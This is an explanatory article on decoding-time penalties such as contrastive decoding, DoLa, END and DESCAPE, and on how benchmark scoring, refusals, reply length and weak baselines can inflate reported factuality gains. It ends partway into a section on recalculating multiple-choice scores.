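# Confounds in comparing factuality scores across decoding methods and model families

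## How decoding penalties work and how factuality is scored

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to produce an answer, one fragment at a time, without changing the network's weights. Since 2022 researchers have proposed many decoding-time penalties, which are decoding rules that lower the scores of some candidate fragments. Several of the papers that introduced these penalties report large gains on factuality benchmarks without further training and without giving the model anything to look up.

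The reports suggest that a model can store a fact in its weights and still write a falsehood because ordinary decoding fails to select the fact. Researchers call such stored facts parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts supplied in the prompt. This explanation may well be right in some cases, but a benchmark score can also rise because the model declines fewer questions, writes longer replies, answers "yes" more often, or is compared with a weak baseline. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the penalties are calculated and how each benchmark awards points.

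### From scores to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unicorn", for instance, may consist of "unic" and "orn". At every step the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and a final matrix converts the output of the last layer into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so the softmax function rescales the whole set into probabilities that sum to one:

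$$p(x) = \frac{e^{z_x/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

Here $z_x$ is the logit of token $x$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads them more evenly.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. As the temperature falls to zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which in principle returns the same answer every time. With sampling, a model's score can vary slightly between runs, which matters when a paper reports a gain of a point or two.

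Many benchmarks score ready-made answers instead of ones the model writes. The probability of an entire answer $a$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because such products are tiny, evaluators add up logarithms:

$$s(a) = \sum_j \log p(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_{<j})$$

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so extra tokens can lower the total but never raise it. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) plots these totals for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests, unlike a base model, which has only learned to predict text). For one question, a false answer of four tokens had a higher total than three true answers of 9, 11 and 13 tokens. Summed log-probabilities therefore favour short answers even before any penalty is applied.

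### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted better prose. They observed that a search for the most probable text yields short, repetitive passages, and that small models show this fault more often than large ones. Their remedy runs two models side by side: a large "expert" and a small "amateur" from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. For each candidate token the decoder computes

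$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{amateur}}(x)}$$

and prefers tokens for which the difference is large. In their illustration the expert puts much of its probability on repeats of "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". The correct continuation, "1961", has an expert probability of only 0.1, and the subtraction puts it well ahead of both.

Without a safeguard, the subtraction can give nonsense tokens high scores and obvious continuations low ones. In the same illustration, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the expert and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the amateur. Both probabilities are negligible, but the ratio between them was so large that "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of any token, 10.6. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is close to zero and worse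 continuations score higher.

Li and colleagues dealt with both failures by a plausibility cut-off, which the papers call the adaptive plausibility constraint. Only tokens in the following set may compete:

$$V_{\text{head}} = \{x : p_{\text{expert}}(x) \geq \alpha \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used throughout, the decoder keeps only tokens that the expert model considers at least a tenth as probable as its top token. It gives every other token a score of minus infinity. When the expert is almost certain, only one token remains and the contrast has no effect.

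The original evaluation measured coherence, fluency and variety of vocabulary in news, Wikipedia and story text, but not factual accuracy. The formula only needs a weaker source of token scores to subtract, and later researchers have used several. For models that answer questions about images, a common choice is the same model given a noisy copy of the picture.

### DoLa

*DoLa* ("Decoding by Contrasting Layers"; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the scores of an earlier layer of the same network instead of those of a second model. This lengthens decoding time by only 1 to 8 percent.

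The procedure starts with a readout from the earlier layers. The matrix that converts the last layer's output into logits can also be applied to an intermediate layer's output, because each layer adds its contribution to a running vector of fixed dimension. Applying the matrix early, followed by softmax, gives a full set of next-token probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which later tested DoLa on ten models, describes this readout, usually called the logit lens, and notes that it can reveal only information that the final matrix can decode linearly.

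DoLa next chooses which layer to subtract. For every candidate layer $j$ it measures how far the early distribution $q_j$ lies from the final one $q_N$, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q_N \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q_j \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_N + q_j)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, weighted by the first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds $\log 2$. For each token, DoLa selects the layer with the largest divergence as the "premature" layer $M$.

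DoLa's pool of candidate layers is a tunable setting. For LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues considered only the even-numbered layers of the model's 32, split them into a lower and an upper half, and used validation data to choose between the halves. The upper half won on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the lower half won on FACTOR and on arithmetic word problems. They attribute this to length, because TruthfulQA's short answers depend on a few factual tokens, while FACTOR's long sentences contain many tokens that need no contrast. That explanation may be right, but a "DoLa" score in a results table still comes from a procedure tuned to each task, while the greedy baseline has no such setting to tune.

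From here on the arithmetic is that of contrastive decoding, with layer $M$ in the amateur's place:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \geq 0.1 \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A softmax over $F$ gives the new probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues found that a model decoding from the altered distribution sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty of 1.2 for text that the model generates. In the usual implementation, the decoder divides the score of any token already in the text by 1.2 if the score is positive and multiplies it by 1.2 if it is negative, which lowers the score in both cases. The cut-off and the repetition penalty can each change a benchmark result even without the contrast, so some later experiments remove the contrast and keep the rest.

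Multiple-choice scoring needs a further adjustment to the cut-off. A single barred token would make a whole reference answer's score minus infinity, so Chuang and colleagues scored barred tokens at −1000 instead. Ordinary log-ratios are mostly small, so an answer with one more barred token than its rival will lose almost regardless of the contrast between layers.

### One token, worked through

Olympia is the capital of Washington State, but Seattle is better known. Chuang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate their idea that the probability of "Seattle" stays much the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia" grows towards the top layers. The probabilities below are invented, and every unlisted token has a final-layer probability below 0.05.

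| Candidate token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Log-ratio | Survives the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.39 | yes |
| a rare token | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 | no |

Greedy decoding outputs "Seattle". Contrasting the two layers ranks "Olympia" above "Seattle" because the probability of "Olympia" quadrupled between them. The rare token's probability grew a hundredfold, so it would rank first on the log-ratio alone. The cut-off excludes it because its probability is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.05 (a tenth of 0.50). The softmax over the two remaining tokens gives "Olympia" 0.80 and "Seattle" 0.20.

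The output depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold drops to 0.005 and the decoder selects the rare token. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold rises to 0.45, which leaves "Seattle" as the only candidate, so the output matches greedy decoding.

The calculation does not take into account whether an answer is true. If the question were about the state's largest city and the six probabilities stayed the same, DoLa would again change the answer from "Seattle" to "Olympia", this time replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The rule favours tokens whose probability grows between two layers, so it improves factuality only to the extent that the probabilities of true answers grow more than those of false ones. Whether they do has to be tested, and may vary between models.

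### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which span 38 categories, to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, when they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that seven years of bad luck follow. They tested their first batch of questions on that model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Each question has a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones.

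In the main, free-form version, the model writes an answer by greedy decoding. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100 percent. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The truthful-and-informative rate is the share of answers that pass both tests. The best model in their experiments gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21 percent. A human participant scored 94 and 87 percent on the same two measures.

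People did the original grading. Lin and colleagues trained a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, as a cheaper substitute. Their GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, matched 90 to 96 percent of the human verdicts on truthfulness. Da Silva and colleagues left out the free-form task because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models that this grading requires. Another method scores the text of a reply by its similarity to the closest true reference answer minus its similarity to the closest false one. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) warns that a judge model's labels are not accuracy and are not directly comparable with the paper's own scoring of free-form answers. Two papers that both report "TruthfulQA, generation" can therefore have measured different things.

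In the multiple-choice versions the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes the log-probability $s(a)$ of each reference answer and derives one of three scores, averaged over all questions:

- MC1 sets one designated true answer against the false ones. The question earns a point if the true answer has the highest score.
- MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, $\sum_{\text{true}} e^{s(a)} / \sum_{\text{all}} e^{s(a)}$. Lin and colleagues proposed this one in the original paper, without the name.
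- MC3 is the fraction of the true answers that score above every false answer.

Suppose a question has two true answers, with log-probabilities of −8 and −12, and two false ones, at −9 and −13. The first true answer is the designated one and scores above both false ones, so MC1 is 1. The second true answer scores below −9, so MC3 is 0.5. MC2, which is computed from the exponentials of the log-probabilities, is 0.73. Doubling all four log-probabilities preserves the order of the answers, so MC1 and MC3 stay the same, but MC2 rises to 0.88 because it depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Sun's method re-ranks answers with a trained classifier (called CHAIR, but unrelated to the image metric of that name described below), and he multiplied the classifier's scores by 300 before computing MC2. The factor has no effect on MC1 or MC3. DoLa's published MC2 figures also depended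 on a step in the computation that others have since corrected.

Many evaluators have also changed the multiple-choice format, and now show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a later post by the benchmark's creators, points out that several of the false options in MC1 may be paraphrases of one another, so a model can do better than chance by choosing the odd one out. The post recommends a version with one true and one false answer of similar length. Nearly all the models it compares did better on the new version than on the old, which is evidence that use of this trick is not yet widespread.

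### Other tests of factual recall

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built FACTOR out of existing documents. Each item consists of the opening of a text and four possible next sentences: the original and three false variants, which another language model produced by small edits. One original sentence has a man becoming Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985; a false variant has 1987. The evaluated model earns a point if the original has the highest mean log-probability per token,

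$$\frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|},$$

where $t$ is the opening, $c$ the sentence and $|c|$ its length in tokens. The division takes out most of the advantage that short answers enjoy on TruthfulQA. Blind guessing scores 25 percent. The Wikipedia set has 2,994 items and the news set 1,036, and papers on decoding commonly report these two. FACTOR contains no refusals and no judge model, so a gain on it has fewer possible causes. Then again, the model only ranks sentences that someone else has written.

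TriviaQA is closer to plain recall. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected about 95,000 questions and answers from trivia enthusiasts and paired them with documents in which a reading system could look for the answer. Studies of parametric knowledge leave the documents out. Each correct answer is a string of text, such as "The Guns of Navarone", along with its aliases. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 aliases per answer. A strict scorer gives a point when the reply equals one of these strings after minor changes to capitals and punctuation. A lenient scorer gives a point when one of the strings appears anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

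HaluEval QA tests whether a model can recognize false answers. Each question has one correct answer and one plausible false answer written by ChatGPT. The model receives the question with one of the two and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it contains made-up information. Each correct judgment earns a point, so the score depends partly on how readily the model answers "yes".

Two more benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR, apply only to models that take images as input, and they count errors about what a picture contains, not about stored facts about the world. POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of which have "yes" as the right answer. Papers report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of objects present that received a "yes". CHAIR usually refers to a metric for image descriptions. It gives the percentage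 of mentioned objects that are absent from the picture and the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one such object. Lower is better on both, but a model can lower them by describing less.

### The claim of 2023

Chuang and colleagues reported in 2023 that DoLa raised the TruthfulQA scores of Meta's first LLaMA models, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, by 12 to 17 percentage points. The scores are the percentage of free-form answers judged both truthful and informative, and part of the later dispute is about what contributed to the increase. Those models are long out of date, but Da Silva and colleagues count DoLa among the most influential methods of its kind.

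Chuang and colleagues' explanation for the method is that the later layers hold the facts. Earlier work had found grammatical information in the lower layers of language models and information about meaning in the higher ones, as well as neurons tied to particular facts near the top of BERT, an older model. Chuang and colleagues observed that when LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, whereas words like "was" and "the" had settled by the middle of the network. They then ran the model over news text in which annotators had marked the names. The layer whose prediction differed most from the final one was layer 20 or higher for 59 percent of the tokens in names, compared with 22 percent of other tokens.

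These measurements support the claim that the network settles names late, but they don't establish that the late changes make those names more likely to be correct. If the explanation is correct, DoLa's improvement is a selective gain, meaning that the method acts differently on true and false content. A uniform shift, such as fewer refusals or longer replies, applies whether or not the content is true, and it can also raise a score. A higher score without more correct recall is called score-gaming here, whether or not anyone intends it. When a model scores ten points higher with a penalty than without one, it may be recalling facts that greedy decoding missed, or its output may have changed in some other way that the benchmark happens to reward.

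## Testing whether the model already knew the answer

A penalty makes better use of stored knowledge if it brings out a fact that greedy decoding misses but some other procedure can get from the same model. Comparing outputs with and without the penalty shows which wrong answers it corrected, but testing whether the model already contained the fact requires a separate measurement with the penalty switched off. A fact that passes this test is recoverable.

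Suppose greedy decoding misses 500 questions and a penalty repairs 50 of them. If repairs are as common among unrecoverable facts as among recoverable ones, stored knowledge explains little of the improvement. If nearly all the repairs fall on recoverable facts, that supports the knowledge explanation, but luck can produce the same pattern. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, sampling at random would repair the question 30 percent of the time without using any information about truth. Sampling would also spoil some answers that greedy decoding gets right, so a fair count subtracts the spoiled answers from the repaired ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the net effect for three models. A random pick from 1,000 sampled answers was right on 13.3 percent of questions on average, compared with 21.2 percent for greedy decoding.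 A penalty that favors true answers should repair more answers than it spoils.

When a model becomes more cautious and declines questions instead of guessing, it makes fewer false statements but recalls nothing new. The effect is harder to classify when a model stops declining questions. It will state some facts that it withheld under greedy decoding, but an instruction to attempt every question might bring out the same facts. Such a gain is real recall, but it comes from a uniform shift toward answering and is no evidence that the penalty separates true answers from false ones.

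### Ways of measuring recoverability

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) generated one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong, and excluded facts with mixed results.

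Six attempts can miss a fact that the model rarely produces, while a very large number lets in lucky guesses. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that guessed at random among the roughly 200 national capitals would be right with probability $p = 0.005$ on each attempt, which gives a 3 percent chance of at least one hit in six attempts and a 99 percent chance in 1,000. Gekhman and colleagues therefore restricted their questions to spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Even so, the 1,000 samples contained a right answer for 44.3 percent of the questions, about twice the greedy score, and the researchers suggest that guessing could explain some of the hits. A single right answer among many samples is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, much weaker than consistent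 success.

The result also depends on how much the model may write before it answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) measures pass@k, the share of questions with at least one right answer among $k$ samples, and finds that it rises when the model reasons first, even at large $k$. Controlled experiments in the paper suggest that this happens because additional tokens allow more computation and because writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to produce. False facts in the reasoning lowered accuracy. Decoding penalties are therefore harder to assess, because a penalty that merely makes replies longer and richer in names could improve recall in the same way.

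Another approach is to ask about the same fact in several ways. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Two supply the original passage up to the missing answer, so the model works in conditions close to its training. Four ask about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and two directions (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

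Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade is the share of right answers among those graded right or wrong. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded, meaning stored, if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage. They count it as known only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. A model might use the passage to infer an answer it does not remember, so they selected facts that are hard to guess from the context and switched off reasoning for this part of the test.

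Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing them did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. The reversed questions were no harder than the originals in multiple-choice form. A recoverability test that only paraphrases the question may therefore miss many stored facts, and one that offers the answer among several options measures recognition, which is easier than recall.

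Gekhman and colleagues avoid judging knowledge by any single reply. They score a whole set of candidate answers and compute the fraction of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The score can be the probability that the model writes the answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states (the vectors passed between its layers). The table gives these scores for Gemma-2-9B on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

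| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

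The choice of candidates can determine whether the scores disagree. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the scores would have ranked them in the same order. Gekhman and colleagues drew the candidates from the model's own samples, which included plausible errors such as "BMW", and added the reference answer if it was missing.

Probes can detect knowledge that never reaches the output, but they are the easiest measure to misread. A classifier trained on questions and answers may learn the facts from its training examples, so that its score reflects what it was taught instead of what the model knew. Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one asked about in training was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. If the false training answers are implausible, the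 probe may learn to recognize answers to which the model gives low probability instead of false ones, so they used errors that the model itself had produced. A probe might also learn which questions the model can answer without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To reduce this risk, they trained it only on questions that greedy decoding got right, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. They did not test how much each precaution contributed. Even a sound probe may pick up information that a given contrast fails to use.

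### How much knowledge stays hidden

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than the $K$ of the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama, so the room for improvement may vary a good deal between model families. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every false candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

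Much of this knowledge is probably out of reach for a decoding penalty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the plausibility cut-off excludes any answer whose first token has less than a tenth of the leading token's probability, whatever the contrast. Gekhman and colleagues' results with the probe show a similar limit. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 22.3 percent, so a better search could add 1.1 percentage points without any new signal about truth.

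Calderon and colleagues found that much stronger models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth, but it directly recalled only 63.3 percent of the encoded facts in the first group, compared with 84.6 percent in the second. Smaller models lack more of the facts altogether. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Researchers who propose decoding penalties mostly test them on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where missing facts probably cause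 a larger share of the errors.

These results make the knowledge explanation plausible. Two of the research groups also showed how to test it, by checking whether an intervention (a prompt or a period of reasoning) repaired recoverable facts more often than other facts.

Simhi and colleagues looked for prompts that would make Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B get known facts wrong. Some prompts contained typos or earlier false answers, and one just asked for factual and precise replies. Across all the prompts, the models erred on 4 to 24 percent of the facts they had answered correctly six times out of six. The researchers then added an instruction to be entirely factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts, but only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the errors on unknown ones.

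The selection of questions probably contributed to this contrast. The models had answered every known question correctly before the researchers altered the prompt, so almost any further change might have restored some correct answers. The mildest prompt, a polite request for accuracy with one worked example, produced errors on 4 to 5 percent of the known facts in TriviaQA and 8 to 12 percent of those in Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google search queries. If a decoding method changes the score by two points, that is well within the range that rewording the prompt can produce.

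In Calderon and colleagues' experiments on models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded. They also checked whether reasoning had made the answers more varied, which would give more chances of a lucky correct answer. The answers to a given question became more consistently correct, which counts against luck. Reporting recovery rates for both encoded and unencoded facts would make the case for a decoding penalty much stronger.

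### Cross-layer entropy decoding

One of the better cases for a penalty comes from Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. DoLa contrasts the final layer with one earlier layer for all candidate tokens. Wu and colleagues argue that different tokens rise at different depths, so their method, END, follows each token separately through a range of layers. If $P_l(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at layer $l$, END computes

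$$q_l(v) = \frac{P_l(v)}{\sum_i P_i(v)}, \qquad H(v) = -\sum_l q_l(v) \log q_l(v), \qquad \text{score}(v) = e^{-\lambda H(v)} P_N(v)$$

The entropy $H$ is high when a token has a similar probability at every layer and low when its probability is concentrated in a few layers. (The paper's formula for $H$ lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text only makes sense with it.) The exponential factor therefore penalizes tokens with steady probabilities and spares those whose probabilities rise suddenly.

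In an invented example with three layers, token A has a probability of 0.30 at every layer, so $H$ is 1.10. Token B's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04 to 0.25, so $H$ is 0.53. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 0.173 and B scores 0.191, so B overtakes A. With $\lambda = 0.25$, A stays ahead, 0.228 to 0.219. Wu and colleagues used values between 0.25 and 0.5 for question answering and chose the exact value through validation runs on each benchmark.

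Using Llama-2-7B-chat, they reported these exact-match scores, in percent:

| Decoding method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| DoLa | 45.2 | 22.7 |
| Activation Decoding | 46.4 | 23.0 |
| END | 46.9 | 24.0 |

END beats greedy decoding by 2.5 and 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 5.6 and 10.1 percent, which sound larger because the baselines are low. Activation Decoding, an older method that uses the sharpness of the model's internal activity over the prompt, comes within 0.5 and 1.0 points of END. Wu and colleagues give no error bars. On a test of 3,000 questions, for example, a score near 22 percent has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. Comparing the methods question by question would be more precise.

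The gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions are still better evidence of recall than the method's most dramatic result. Both benchmarks reward a specific right answer, so better recall would raise both scores. On free-form TruthfulQA, END raised the same model's truthful-and-informative rate from 39.4 to 61.2 percent, but refusals also fell from 20.3 to 5.5 percent. MC1, which doesn't allow refusals, rose by only 0.9 points.

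Wu and colleagues did not test whether the gains fell on recoverable facts. They point out, correctly, that decoding can only amplify knowledge the model already has. But an answer that changes from wrong to right can also be a lucky guess, or a known answer in a form that the exact-match scorer now accepts. Their own illustration gives reason for doubt, because at the step where Llama-2-7B produced "Sun", the start of Sun Yat-sen's name, the probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen" also rose sharply. Entropy seems to separate names from ordinary words there, but not the right name from the wrong ones. Sampling several answers to each question before the trial would have let them separate gains on recoverable facts from other gains.

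### A penalty and a bonus based on attribution

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, introduced a method called DESCAPE that tries to detect errors more directly. They began by silencing blocks of seven layers at a time (strictly, the feed-forward part of each layer, which earlier work had linked to factual recall) and measuring how far the probability of a correct answer fell. The most important block was layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. For a candidate token $v$, the attribution signal is the contribution of that block:

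$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{silenced}}(v)$$

Computing this at every step would require running the model twice, so a small trained network estimates it. The decoder then adds a bonus for moderate values and subtracts a penalty for extreme ones:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v) - 0.5\,\max(0,\ \delta(v) - 3) + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[0.5 \le \delta(v) < 3]$$

A token with $\delta = 2$ gets the bonus, which multiplies its probability by 1.35. A token with $\delta = 5$ gets a penalty of 1, which cuts its probability to 37 percent of its original value. DoLa and END favour tokens that gain most between layers, while DESCAPE penalizes tokens that depend too much on one block. The methods use different quantities, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they rest on nearly opposite ideas of how an error appears inside the model.

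The penalty exists because $\delta$ spiked more often on false tokens than on others. Ryu and colleagues found this by comparing tokens in false passages with all the other tokens in TruthfulQA answers that a judge model had marked wrong. They had also found that $\delta$ is high for names and numbers and close to zero for words like "the". False passages probably contain more names and numbers than the text around them, which could explain much of the difference even if $\delta$ is not sensitive to truth at all.

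DESCAPE runs on beam search, which keeps several partial answers (five here) and returns the one with the best total score, so plain beam search is a fairer baseline than greedy decoding. The figures below are the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative for TruthfulQA, and the percentage of exact matches for TriviaQA.

| Model | TruthfulQA: greedy | Beam search | DESCAPE | TriviaQA: greedy | Beam search | DESCAPE |
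|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 35.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 41.5 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.6 |

The gains on TruthfulQA shrink to 3.6, 0.8 and 0.7 points against beam search. On TriviaQA, DESCAPE scores nearly 14 points lower with Llama, the same with Mistral and 1.2 points higher with Qwen. Ryu and colleagues attribute the weak exact-match scores partly to longer replies. They also show that asking for only the entity or a short phrase raised exact match by 5.5 to 21 points on the two question-answering benchmarks. Changing the format alone can therefore shift scores by several times END's gains.

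The most impressive single result is on biographies, where DESCAPE raised Llama's FACTSCORE from 47.1 to 67.2 percent. FACTSCORE splits a text into separate claims and checks them against a reference source. With Mistral and Qwen, DESCAPE scored less than a point higher than greedy decoding and slightly lower than beam search.

Ryu and colleagues switched the two components off in turn. This ablation is a sound idea because beam search stays on throughout. They ran it on Llama-3.1 with 100 items from each of three benchmarks. One of these, FreshQA, contains questions about current facts, including some with false premises.

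| Setting | TruthfulQA | FreshQA | FACTSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 43.6 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Bonus only | 45.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Penalty only | 51.6 | 55.0 | 60.7 |
| Both | 52.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Both, second run | 48.2 | 55.0 | 61.0 |

Most of the improvement appears to come from the penalty. But two runs of the same full setting differ by 4.6 points on TruthfulQA, half the total improvement in the better run. On FreshQA the second run scores the same as the penalty alone, so the bonus may add nothing. A score near 50 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The FACTSCORE column is also hard to reconcile with the main result, because the two components add 3.8 points here, while in the full evaluation the same model scored 22 points higher with DESCAPE than with beam search.

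Another comparison casts doubt on whether precise information about $\delta$ drives the gains. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the small network's estimate with the real $\delta$, the truthful-and-informative rate fell slightly in all three models, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, even though the estimate and the real value were in the same zone (no adjustment, bonus or penalty) for only 56 to 69 percent of candidates.

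Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not separate missing knowledge from decoding failures. They chose the block of layers using TriviaQA questions that greedy decoding already answered correctly, so these questions contained none of the failures that the method should repair. They also report that when the correct token was ranked first, it stayed there 97.9 to 99.9 percent of the time. This shows that the scoring does little damage to single tokens, but not how often a correct token moved up from a lower rank.

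A small experiment on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two or more facts, comes closest to counting repairs. The published percentages fit a sample of 300 questions, of which beam search answered 104 correctly, DESCAPE 107, and both methods 88. DESCAPE therefore repaired 19 wrong answers and turned 16 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. No one has checked how many of the 19 facts were recoverable.

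Ryu and colleagues also reran END with its default settings, and it scored below greedy decoding on TriviaQA in all three models. With Llama, exact match fell from 35.7 to 24.6 percent, and the average reply grew from 4 tokens to 83. With Qwen, exact match fell from 48.1 to 45.8 percent even though the replies stayed the same length. Wu and colleagues had tuned END for each benchmark, so the default settings may explain the lower scores. Ryu and colleagues also report TriviaQA scores that credit any reply containing the right answer. Many of these are lower than the exact-match scores, which is impossible if both cover the same questions and use the same answer key.

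## Recalculating multiple-choice scores

Multiple-choice scoring avoids the problems with reply formats, because the model cannot refuse a question or phrase a correct answer in a way the answer key doesn't include. But a decoding penalty directly changes the scores of the reference answers, and some of these changes raise the benchmark result for reasons unrelated to truth.

The best-documented case is DoLa on TruthfulQA. Chuang and colleagues reported these scores, in percent, for ordinary scoring and for DoLa:

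| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
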